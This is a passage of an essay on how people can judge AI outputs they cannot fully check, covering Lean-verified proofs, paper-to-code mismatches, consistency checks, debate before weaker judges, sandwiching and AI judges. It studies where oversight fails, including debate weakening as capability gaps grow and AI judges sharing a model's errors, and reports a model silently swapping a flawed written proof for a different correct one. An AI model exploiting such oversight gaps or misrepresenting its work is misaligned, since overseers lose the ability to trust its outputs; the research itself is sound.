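By early December the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, had not decided whether to pay. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the hypothesis the "most classical and compelling" of its prize problems. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, told the BBC that the rules came from "a pre-AI era" and that conversations were continuing. He also said the announcement was "of historic significance" and expected understanding the proof to take time.

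The prize rules require different evidence than the four Lean tests provide. As International Business Times summarises them, a solution must appear in a qualifying outlet, mathematicians must generally accept it, and at least two years must pass after publication. Even if Alpöge had published a paper in December 2026, the institute could not have considered it before December 2028. The rules seem to suit proofs that people check by reading, where an error may take years to surface. They make less sense as a test of correctness when dozens of people can repeat the check in a day. The delay could still be useful, because it gives mathematicians time to find out what the proof contains.

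### Navier-Stokes and the gap between paper and code

The Riemann proof came as code without a paper. OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof came as both code and a paper, which raises the question of whether the code checks the argument in the paper.

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The prize problem asks, roughly, whether a smooth flow must stay smooth or can "blow up", meaning that some quantity grows without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents, directed by its mathematicians, had found a case that blows up. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) attributed mathematicians' confidence in the result to the Lean check, and Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory* reported that the AI needed 88 hours. Two days after the announcement, the European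 Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the result a milestone but said only that the problem "may finally have been resolved".

Three months later, mathematicians still trusted this proof less than the Riemann one. Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*, a Hebrew article relaying the BBC's reporting, attributes this partly to claims that OpenAI had relied on other researchers' earlier work more than it admitted. If true, those claims are a good reason to think less of OpenAI's conduct, but they have no bearing on whether the equations can blow up.

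*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that when an AI translates a written proof into Lean and the result compiles, the written proof may still be wrong, though people tend to conclude that it is correct.

Their simplest example is the claim that *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. This is true because *p*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and neither factor is negative there. They gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, a wrong proof that squares the other factor, giving *p*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 this equals −1, but *p*(0) is 1. They asked the model to write "this argument" in Lean. It found the right factors and returned a correct proof, which compiled. A user who saw only that the Lean code had compiled might have concluded that the wrong proof was correct.

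In another example, the model replaced the written proof with a different one, even though the original was correct. The theorem was that if you square a symmetric matrix and add up the diagonal entries, the total is not negative. The written proof first changes to coordinates in which the matrix is diagonal. The Lean proof skips this step and uses the fact that the total is already a sum of squares, which is arguably a better argument.

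They then compared OpenAI's Navier-Stokes paper with its code. One lemma in the paper concerns a smooth function *F* on a square whose opposite edges join up, and an operation *N* that differentiates in a fixed direction. Undoing *N* makes a function rougher, and the lemma limits by how much. If ‖*F*‖ᵣ is the largest size that *F* or any of its derivatives up to order *r* reaches, the two versions are:

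- in the paper, ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *C*ₘ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₄
- in the Lean code, ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *K*ₘ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₅

To control *m* derivatives of the result, the paper's proof requires *m* + 4 derivatives of *F* and the code's requires *m* + 5, because the two proofs add up waves differently. Any such function is a sum of waves with different frequencies *k*. Undoing *N* can magnify the wave at frequency *k* by a factor of about |*k*|, and taking *m* derivatives can multiply it by up to about |*k*|ᵐ. If *F* has *m* + 4 bounded derivatives, its wave at frequency *k* starts no larger than a constant divided by |*k*|ᵐ⁺⁴, so after both steps its size is at most about 1/|*k*|³. In two dimensions, the number of frequencies at a distance of about *r* grows in proportion to *r*, so the total behaves like 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which is finite. The code uses one more derivative, so it adds up terms of about 1/|*k*|⁴.

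The calculation for four derivatives is short enough to check by hand, and it is correct. The mismatch is therefore not a mistake in the paper, although the Lean code did not check the paper's version. The code proves the final theorem using the weaker estimate, so the theorem does not depend on the stronger one.

The other mismatch they describe is harder to assess. It occurs in a part of the proof which shows that two solutions of the equations must be the same. The paper bounds a certain integral using only the size of the difference between the two solutions. The code's bound also involves how sharply that difference varies, and the code reaches it by another argument. Neither bound easily gives the other. (The code's version does hold at every moment, where the paper's holds only at almost every moment.)

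Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. They do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, but because the code is not a faithful translation of it, they say mathematicians should review the paper as they would any other. OpenAI describes its code as formalising "the results presented in" the paper. If "results" is read generously to mean the main theorems, the mismatches do not contradict this description, but a reader could easily take the word to include the lemmas.

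The mismatches are unsurprising because Lean checks only whether the proof establishes the theorem, not whether it follows the written argument. In this kind of translation, the AI uses the written proof as a guide and revises its Lean proof until Lean accepts it. If the written argument contains a mistake, the AI must depart from it to succeed.

A translation can also change the meaning of a statement. Suppose a textbook defines *n* as the smallest natural number for which the equation *x* + *y* = *n* has no solution in natural numbers. There is no such *n*, since *x* = *n* and *y* = 0 always works. The textbook then sets *r* = 1/(*n* + 1) and states that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. A faithful translator should object that *r* does not exist. But Lean's usual function for "the smallest number such that" returns 0 when no such number exists, so *r* becomes 1 and the code compiles.

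Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can detect this problem in every case, not even one that could solve the halting problem, which asks whether any given program will ever stop. They conclude that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem. This is true of the worst cases they constructed, but it does not show how often a translator would make mistakes on an ordinary paper. A translator could also refuse doubtful cases or ask the author to clarify.

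Their account of a project at Meta is more useful in practice. In spring 2026 Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean code. It relied mainly on other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. In its paper, Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements in one of the books. A Lean user named Jack McCarthy looked through these statements and could not find one without a fatal error, although all of that code had compiled.

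AI can also help find such mismatches. GPT-6 Astra found the one between four and five derivatives in under four minutes, although Bastounis and colleagues still had to check by hand that it was right. Companies could run similar comparisons on their own papers and publish the differences.

### The October release

The evidence is weaker for most of the papers that OpenAI released in October. Sources differ on how many there are. Xena gives 722 papers, while Understanding AI gives 706 significant results. Xena also gives two figures for how many have Lean code. In one place it says around 45%, and in another it counts 290 theorems with code, which would be 40%.

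For about 38 of those 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. Its Lean code instead proves the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Xena considers impressive in itself. OpenAI supplied some Lean code with each of these papers without claiming that it proved the main theorem, but a reader who saw "Lean code available" could easily have assumed it did.

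If Xena's counts are right, about 252 of the 722 papers (35%) have Lean code that states their main theorem. In mid-November nobody had yet put all of those through the four tests, although the Xena author had no reason to expect failures. For the other 470 or so, someone has to check the main theorem by reading the written proof. The three papers retracted so far all had the same sign error, and none had Lean code. This is consistent with the code offering some protection, but three papers that share one error are too few to show it.

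"An AI proved it and there is Lean code" can describe results that have been checked to very different degrees. Dozens of people have confirmed that the code for the Riemann Hypothesis proves the theorem, while the main result on Lech's conjecture depends on an unreviewed paper.

### Knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why

It is useful to know that a theorem is true even if nobody knows why. Mathematicians had proved many results on the condition that the Riemann Hypothesis holds, and those results no longer need the condition. (Some of them need the generalised version, so they have to wait for the same kind of certificate.)

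But most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, and they hoped a proof would also teach them something. In a March interview quoted by Understanding AI, Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, said people prize such problems partly because they expect the solution to need a new type of mathematics, or a new connection between areas that had seemed unrelated. Someone who understood the new idea could try it on other problems, but a list of 17 million lines that all pass the computer's check does not give anyone that idea.

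The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes Tao on this kind of work: "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did." He compared it to strip-mining, which takes everything of value and leaves the land barren. The newspaper misleadingly compares the Riemann proof to a calculator that gives an answer without showing how it got there. Lean code contains every step, but the proof lacks an account short enough for a person to keep in mind, which would pick out the few steps that matter and explain why they work.

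Digesting the proof means producing such an account, and this work has begun. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, reports that one team cut the code to about 76,000 lines and found it correct. If that is right, more than 99% of the original code was unnecessary. The shortened version is still very long, but a few specialists could read all of it.

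An earlier case suggests that Tao's verdict may be too pessimistic in the longer run. In October an OpenAI model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step towards the full one, and mathematicians have since analysed that proof in detail. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that it combines many ideas which people had toyed with but had lacked the courage or foresight to put together. Number theorists learned this from the proof within about seven weeks. At first glance, Keating found the proof of the full hypothesis "completely different", so mathematicians may take longer to understand it and may also learn more from it.

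Anyone who writes up the Riemann proof for human readers will have to translate from code to English, and this translation can go wrong too. Bastounis and colleagues point out that someone has to establish that the English means the same as the code. They worry most that mathematicians could accept a wrong explanation of the Riemann Hypothesis because there is correct Lean code behind it. The hypothesis would still be true, but people would be building on ideas that don't work. Lean cannot rule this out, so referees will have to read the explanation in the ordinary way.

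## Judging answers that come without a proof

Most answers come without anything like a Lean proof. Nobody can formally prove that a defendant should get bail or that a research paper deserves publication, and nobody can prove in 2026 that a forecast for 2035 is right. Someone who can't follow the reasoning behind such an answer can still look for contradictions, hear a second system argue the other side, compare the answer with what experts know, ask another AI, or wait and see what happens.

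### Looking for contradictions

Suppose a model gives an event a 70% chance of happening and, when asked separately, a 50% chance of not happening. The two figures add up to 120% instead of 100%, so at least one of them is wrong. A judge can see this without knowing anything about the event, but can't tell which figure is wrong. If the model had answered 70% and 30%, it would have passed the check but could still be badly wrong, for example if events of that kind happen only one time in five.

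Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turn this into a general method. The judge finds a rule for how the correct answers to certain related questions must relate to each other, then searches for questions on which the model's answers break that rule.

Fluri and colleagues first tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. It rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game, so the rating should stay the same. They rotated and mirrored 200,000 such positions. In 0.6% of them, or about 1,200, the rating moved by more than 0.25, an eighth of the whole scale.

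The rating should also stay about the same after the program's own recommended move, because the rating already assumes the best play from both sides. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move it put Black's chance at 0%, because the move let White go for checkmate.

A beginner who knows the rules can see that these ratings contradict each other, even though no human could rate the positions better than Leela. But large contradictions are rare, and they become rarer as Leela gets stronger. When Leela searched eight times as many positions before each rating, the number of large contradictions fell by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. Random testing may therefore find very few in a strong system. A program that searched for bad cases found up to nine times as many as random testing did.

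The second experiment used forecasts, which nobody could yet mark as right or wrong. Fluri and colleagues scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2. The 70% and 50% in the example above score exactly 0.2, so that violation does not count as strong.

| Rule | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and of its negation add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
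| Rewording a question does not change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| A sporting record, or a running total, only moves in one direction over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| The chance of A times the chance of B given A equals the chance of B times the chance of A given B | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Both models are old, and the newer one did better on every rule. It improved least on the last one, Bayes' rule, so more complicated rules may still expose errors after models learn to satisfy the simple ones.

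In the third experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 real suspects, and then to altered versions of each suspect with a clearly better or worse criminal record. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail to the original suspect but granted it when the record was worse. Lawyers may disagree about who should get bail, but hardly anyone thinks an extra crime is a reason to grant it. Passing this test doesn't show that a model makes good bail decisions, though, because a model that refused bail to everybody would pass perfectly.

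In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) examined whether consistency indicates accuracy by comparing the two on questions whose outcomes the researchers knew. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

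They measured inconsistency by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. Someone who took 70% and 50% as fair prices would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. They would spend $1.20 to get back exactly $1. In the betting market that Paleka and colleagues use, if *p* is the forecast for an event and *q* the forecast for its negation, the guaranteed profit is

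−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*))

The formula gives zero when *p* and *q* add up to 1. For 70% and 50% it gives 0.043, well above the 0.01 threshold for a failure. It gives more weight to errors near 0% and 100%. Forecasts of 50% and 60% score 0.010, while 89% and 1% score 0.057, although both pairs miss 100% by ten points. This seems right, since a forecast of 89% implies an 11% chance of the opposite outcome, which is eleven times the 1% forecast.

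On some rules, including one about conditional probabilities, the forecasters' consistency had a correlation above 0.9 with their accuracy. Consistency on other rules gave little information about accuracy. Paleka and colleagues then adjusted a model's forecasts on related questions to make them consistent with each other. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not on other rules, and were no more accurate. Fluri and colleagues had seen something similar when they told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its negation. Strong violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those of the rewording rule rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

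Consistency therefore seems to result from good forecasting rather than cause it. A judge who wants the checks to stay informative should withhold some of them from the people who train the model.

### Debate before a weaker judge

Consistency checks can show that something is wrong, but they can't pick out the right answer. Debate is meant to help a judge find it. In the usual experiment, two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers to a question. They write arguments and reply to each other, often for three rounds, and then a weaker judge reads the transcript and chooses an answer. The judge has to follow the arguments but doesn't have to think of them. Researchers hope that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend, and the theory of interactive proofs gives this some support.

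In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked judges questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not see. The debaters had the full story and could quote from it, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. For comparison, other judges questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

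| What help the judge had | Human judges right | AI judges right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |

People who could read the story were right at least 89% of the time, so debate made up for nearly all of the human judges' disadvantage in not being able to read it. The judges' confidence was also a fair guide to their accuracy. They were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they got 94% of those right.

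Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive, for instance by having them write up to 16 versions of an argument and keeping the one most likely to win. As the models became more persuasive, judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser, because persuasiveness then helped the wrong answers more than the right ones.

These results are encouraging, but the task suited debate unusually well. The judges had the ability to answer the questions and lacked only information, which the debaters could supply in quotations that the judges knew to be genuine. Khan and colleagues point out that without such quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story.

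Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate with AI judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate beat a single adviser on every kind of task, but that adviser was wrong half the time and so was easy to beat. Comparing debate with a judge who answers alone is more useful.

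Debate usually helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, although the judge did better still with the text itself. It helped little or not at all when the judge had the same information but was weaker than the debaters. GPT-3.5 gained a small but statistically significant amount as a judge, Gemini Pro 1.0 gained nothing significant, and Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better without the debate. These results are discouraging for using debate on problems that are too hard for the judge, because there the judge lacks ability more than information.

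Kenton and colleagues also let the strong model choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use AI. It chose correctly on 84% of the text questions where the judge and debaters had the same information. Judges who heard only this model tended to agree with it whether it was right or wrong. Judges who also heard an opponent caught many more of its errors but also rejected more of its correct answers.

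As with a stricter judge of proofs, whether that is worthwhile depends on the base rate and on which error does more harm. Suppose the model is right on 84 questions out of 100. A judge who always agrees with it is also right 84 times but catches none of its 16 errors. If a debate leads the judge to accept 75 of the 84 right answers and reject 8 of the 16 wrong ones, the judge is right 83 times. The score barely changes, but false acceptances fall from 16 to 8 and false rejections rise from 0 to 9.

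In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues studied how debate works as the gap between judge and debaters grows. They measured the gap with Elo ratings, which come from chess. A player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in eleven. The researchers gave each model one rating for general ability, taken from a website where people vote on models' answers, and separate ratings for how well it debates and how well it judges debates.

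In one model, general ability makes no difference to skill at a task below some minimum. Above it, skill rises with ability and eventually levels off, as it does in noughts and crosses once both players know the perfect strategy. In debates on one set of questions, more capable models made better judges, but more capable debaters were no better at defeating a judge. This is encouraging because it suggests that work on improving judges would be worthwhile.

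The estimate for large gaps is much less encouraging. Engels and colleagues put debate's chance of success at 51.7% when the overall gap is 400 points, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Their figure already allows for a chain of judges, in which each model that passes inspection then inspects a slightly stronger one. Every inspection has to succeed, and four inspections that each succeed 90% of the time all succeed only 66% of the time. The estimate is rough because it comes from straight lines fitted to results from simple games, but it does not suggest that debate alone could supervise a much stronger system.

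Most people who use AI don't hold a debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of the judge with a single adviser. In earlier experiments, human judges in that position made many of their mistakes because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. A user can get part of the benefit of a debate by asking a second model for the best case against the answer, preferably with quotations or calculations that the user can check.

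Another idea is to train the system to write answers that a weaker checker can follow, which Kirchner and colleagues explored in 2024. The checker then needs only enough skill to follow each step, and can catch a bad step that a denser answer would have hidden. But this training may reduce accuracy, because rewarding only arguments the checker can follow discourages correct methods that it can't. If the reward is simply the checker's approval, the system resembles Khan and colleagues' single adviser, and training may make its wrong answers more convincing. The trainer needs some questions with known answers to notice this.

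### Tests where experts already know the answer

The debate experiments could measure judges' accuracy only because somebody already had the correct answers. Researchers call this kind of test "sandwiching". According to Kenton and colleagues, Bowman and colleagues set out the idea in 2022. In sandwiching, a model's ability lies between that of a weaker group of people and a stronger one. The weaker group uses the model to try to match the stronger group's performance without the stronger group's help.

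For example, people with no medical training could use an AI system to diagnose a set of cases, and doctors could then mark their diagnoses. The judges need no medical knowledge, but the people who run the test need access to someone who has it. (Khan and Kenton both replaced the expert group with stored answers, which is cheaper.)

When a way of judging answers is tested on questions that doctors can answer, a bad result is more informative than a good one. If the method fails on these questions, nobody should rely on it for questions that doctors can't answer. If it succeeds, it may still fail on harder questions, where the model could make mistakes that no doctor would make or notice.

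Research is harder to test in this way because a research question may have many good answers and no answer key. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the findings. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

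The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 in model credit and further credit for experiments. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results. The authors thought the agents' first ideas resembled their own, but the agents dropped those ideas after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model credit unspent. One tried a few signals that failed and concluded in its paper that no such signal could work, which the paper's reviewer called "a huge leap". When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the questions with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures.

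The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. This probably doesn't explain the result, because many of the faults are plain to an outsider. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, and one had no figures in its main text. But the bias could matter a great deal in a closer case. If an agent found a better approach than the reviewers' own, they might be less likely than others to recognise it. Two questions are also too few to support much of a conclusion about research in general or about later models.

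The usual alternative is to send AI-written papers to a conference without saying who wrote them. This removes the bias, but the reviewers are worse judges. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the review. A company can also submit many papers and report only the successes. If a poor paper has a 5% chance of acceptance, a company that submits 20 such papers has a 64% chance of getting at least one accepted.

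### AI judges and shared errors

Grading by the original authors takes days of expert time, so people increasingly ask another AI instead, as Kirgis and colleagues' agents did. One AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the points that human experts later made, such as the use of hand-picked examples, but listed them among minor complaints. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats. A more lenient AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

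The strict reviewer was right both times, but a program that rejected everything would have been too. Kirgis and colleagues say they cannot tell the two apart from their results. To find out, someone would have to give the reviewer good papers too and count how many it rejects.

The main argument for AI judges is that they are fast, cheap and often agree with people. Huyen reports a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 agreed with human judges 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. She also describes several biases in the AI judges of that period:

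- They tended to prefer their own answers. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher.
- They often preferred whichever answer came first.
- They preferred answers of about 100 words with factual errors to correct answers of about 50 words.
- They could give different scores to the same answer on different occasions.

Some of these biases are easy to correct. For example, a tester can show each pair of answers in both orders or set a word limit, and Khan and colleagues did both. Putting examples in the instructions raised GPT-4's consistency from 65% to 77.5%, although a consistent judge may make the same mistake every time.

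Agreement with people is also the wrong standard for answers that people can't judge. If human judges fall for a certain kind of bad argument, an AI judge that falls for it too will get a higher score for agreement.

A bigger danger is that the judge may share the model's errors. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. An unrelated judge accepts 72 of the right answers and 2 of the 20 wrong ones, so 97% of the accepted answers are right. Now suppose the judge makes the same mistakes as the model on 10 of the 20 questions the model got wrong. It accepts all 10 of those wrong answers and 1 of the other 10. It still accepts 72 right answers, but they are now only 87% of the 83 it accepts.

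The user sees only that the judge accepted 83 answers instead of 74, which looks like an improvement. Using a judge from another company should help, but models from different companies learn from much of the same text and may make the same mistakes. It is better to measure the overlap directly, by collecting questions that the first model gets wrong and checking how often the judge accepts those wrong answers. This again requires some questions with known answers, and it can't reveal an error that people share with both models.

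### Waiting for the outcome

If a model predicts that a drug will kill a certain bacterium, a laboratory can test the prediction. The judge doesn't have to understand the prediction or trust the model, and a persuasive explanation can't change the result. Testing is also the only method here that can reliably expose errors shared by the model, the AI judge and the human experts.

A single outcome usually isn't enough to judge a forecaster. Suppose one forecaster's "70%" events happen 70% of the time and another's happen only 60% of the time. After 20 such forecasts, the first will have been correct about 14 times and the second about 12, but luck could easily shift either number by two. After 200 independent forecasts, the expected numbers are 140 and 120, and luck typically shifts each by about seven, so the difference will usually be clear.

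How long it takes to learn whether an answer was right depends on the question. Testing a drug on bacteria may take a laboratory days, but measuring patients' five-year survival takes five years. Paleka and colleagues scored models on questions whose answers became known within a few months in 2024. They also published 3,000 consistency checks on forecasts for 2028, which people can use now, before the outcomes are known. The models that made the forecasts may no longer be in use by then.

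A tester can avoid waiting for a forecast's outcome by asking about past events, but the model may have read what happened. Even without this problem, a stronger model may get a worse Brier score than a weaker one because its training data ends earlier, so it knows less about recent events.

Some outcomes can never be observed. If a court keeps a suspect in jail because a model predicts another crime, nobody can find out whether the suspect would have committed it. Fluri and colleagues give this as one reason why claims about AI in legal decisions are hard to settle. Rejected advice has the same problem, since a treatment no patient receives produces no results.

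A forecast can also change what it predicts. If a model gives a bridge an 80% chance of collapse and the city closes it for repairs, the bridge will probably stand. The forecast would then get a poor Brier score even though it was a useful warning.

### The methods compared

| Method | What the judge must know or have | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency checks | A rule that links the correct answers to related questions | Answers that cannot all be right | Answers that fit together but are wrong |
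| Debate | Enough to follow both sides, and preferably a way to check their evidence | False claims that an opponent can expose | Errors in arguments that are too hard for the judge |
| Training for answers that a weaker checker can follow | Enough to check each step | Bad steps that a denser answer would hide | Correct answers that the checker can't follow, and convincing errors |
| Sandwiching | Nothing special, but the testers need experts or stored answers | Ways of judging that fail on questions experts can answer | Failures that appear only beyond the experts' ability |
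| Grading by experts with unpublished work on the question | Detailed knowledge of the same question | Weak evidence, poor choices and false claims of novelty | Better approaches that the experts don't recognise |
| AI judges | Some known answers, to measure the AI judge's errors | Many ordinary mistakes, quickly and cheaply | Errors that the AI judge shares with the model |
| Waiting for the outcome | How to measure the outcome, and enough cases to rule out luck | Wrong predictions, including those that everyone believed | Distant outcomes, and the results of options that nobody chose |

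## Good answers taken for mistakes

A judge who can't evaluate an answer directly often compares it with what a competent person would have done. This usually works, because most departures from good practice are mistakes. But an answer that is better than good practice also departs from it, so the judge may reject it as a mistake. Manheim imagines an AI system that recommends a treatment which doctors believe is wrong for the patient. The doctors will turn the advice down even if it is right.

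Judging answers by comparing them with one's own makes poor work much easier to recognise than excellent work. Suppose a student gets 6 out of 10 questions right on a test and then marks three other papers against her own answers.

| Paper | Answers that are right | Mark from the student |
|---|---|---|
| Gives exactly the same answers as the student | 6 | 10 |
| Gets everything right | 10 | 6 |
| Gets 3 of the student's 6 right answers, and gives different wrong answers to the rest | 3 | 3 |

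The student marks the poor paper accurately, but prefers a copy of her own work to a perfect paper. (An answer key with mistakes in it has the same effect, which is one way a benchmark can mark a right answer wrong.)

### Move 37 and move 78

The best-known case comes from Go, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 board to surround the most territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, won four of five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. At move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's. Players learn to make this kind of move closer to the edge, because on the fifth line it lets the opponent take a lot of territory along the edge.

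Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalls that professional commentators at first thought AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol was a mistake. According to Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, they used words like "beautiful" and "creative" once they were over the shock, and Lee spent 15 minutes on his reply. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo five months earlier, says on Google Arts & Culture that no experienced human would have played the move. He adds that AlphaGo calculated the chance of a player choosing it as one in ten thousand.

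The figure of one in ten thousand was AlphaGo's estimate of how likely a human player was to choose move 37, not of how good the move was. Google DeepMind explains that AlphaGo first studied thousands of expert games to learn how people play, which let it make such estimates. About 325 points on the board were still empty, so a stone placed at random would have landed on that point about once in 325 tries. The estimate for a trained player was some 30 times lower, which suggests that training teaches people to avoid the move. AlphaGo played it anyway because it had also practised against itself and, when it searched ahead, it rated the move above the ones that people prefer.

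AlphaGo won the game, and Hassabis writes that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place. But he runs the company that built AlphaGo, and a win doesn't prove that every move was good. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) describes an early AlphaGo move in the fifth game that looked like a mistake but might have been creative. AlphaGo won that game too, so we can't tell from the result which it was. A more informative test would be to have strong programs play many games from the position before move 37, half with AlphaGo's move and half with the usual human choice.

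In the fourth game, Lee played move 78, which many professionals called a "divine move". It led AlphaGo to misjudge the position and play badly, and the program resigned at move 180. That June, Aja Huang of the DeepMind team said they had fixed the weakness, and that the program would now answer move 78 properly and keep its lead. If so, the move would not have won against the best reply. It was still an excellent choice against the version of AlphaGo Lee faced, but the result makes it look stronger than it was.

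### Backgammon openings and gravitational-wave detectors

The evidence about individual moves is better in backgammon. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon, a program that learned backgammon by playing against itself. For some opening rolls, such as a 2 and a 1, experts usually left a single piece exposed on a valuable point and hoped to cover it next turn. TD-Gammon instead separated its two rearmost pieces. Experts tested the two options with "rollouts", in which a computer plays on from the position thousands of times with each option. The results supported TD-Gammon's choice, and many tournament players changed their openings.

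Backgammon players have trouble discovering which opening move is better just by playing, because the luck of the dice hides small differences. If one option wins 51% of games and the other wins 50%, a player would need to try each about 40,000 times to be reasonably sure which was better. Nobody plays that many games from one opening roll, so experts could share a wrong opinion for decades without noticing. Rollouts can also mislead if the program playing them handles one of the resulting positions badly.

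An example from physics is less settled. Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space from events such as the collision of two black holes. The LIGO detectors find them by splitting a laser beam, sending the light down two 4 km arms, and comparing what returns. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, used an algorithm to look for better arrangements of lasers, mirrors and beam splitters. People had tried very few of the possibilities, since even ten parts allow more than 100 million layouts.

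After about 1.5 million hours of processor time, the algorithm had found 50 designs that beat LIGO's planned next-generation detector in simulation. (The paper's breakdown by type of target adds up to 59.) Krenn and colleagues first tuned the settings of the human design for each task, so any improvement had to come from a better layout.

Krenn and colleagues describe the designs as "initially unorthodox". In most of the designs they examined, laser light enters the arms from the far ends, whereas in LIGO it enters from the corner where the arms meet. One such design needs two 36-watt lasers instead of a single 152-watt one, and the researchers worked out why it performs well. The two lasers are exactly out of step and a mirror covers one of the two outputs, so the lasers' light cancels at the other output while the signals from the arms add up.

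The physicists were in a better position than the Go commentators, because every strange design came with a score. But the score is only as reliable as the simulation, and the designs haven't had a test comparable to a game against an opponent. If the simulation is right, the best design for observing the aftermath of neutron-star collisions is on average 4.1 times as sensitive as the tuned human one. It would detect events about four times as far away, covering nearly 70 times the volume of space, so Krenn and colleagues expect it to record up to 68.7 times as many events.

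### The strange answers that were bad

The same project shows that many strange answers deserve rejection, though few people will ever hear about the rejected ones. Krenn and colleagues scored each design at 100 frequencies because using fewer often led to "pathological solutions", presumably designs that did well at the tested frequencies and badly in between. They also had to penalise designs that sent unreasonable amounts of light through the parts.

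People tell stories about brilliant surprises like AlphaGo's move 37 more often than about ordinary blunders. Suppose a program makes 200 moves that shock the commentators, of which 20 are brilliant and 180 are blunders. If 15 of the brilliant moves and 2 of the blunders become famous, 88% of the famous moves are brilliant, although only 10% of all the shocking moves were. Someone who learned from the famous moves to trust shocking ones would accept nine blunders for every brilliant move.

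Go, backgammon and the detectors show that an excellent answer can look wrong to experts, but not how often this happens. Measuring that would require recording experts' objections as they make them and testing them all, including those that seem obviously right. Strong programs make this easy for board games, but it would be much harder in medicine. The list of famous cases also leaves out good answers that experts rejected and nobody tested, so it could make such mistakes seem either more or less common than they are.

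### Judging people who know more

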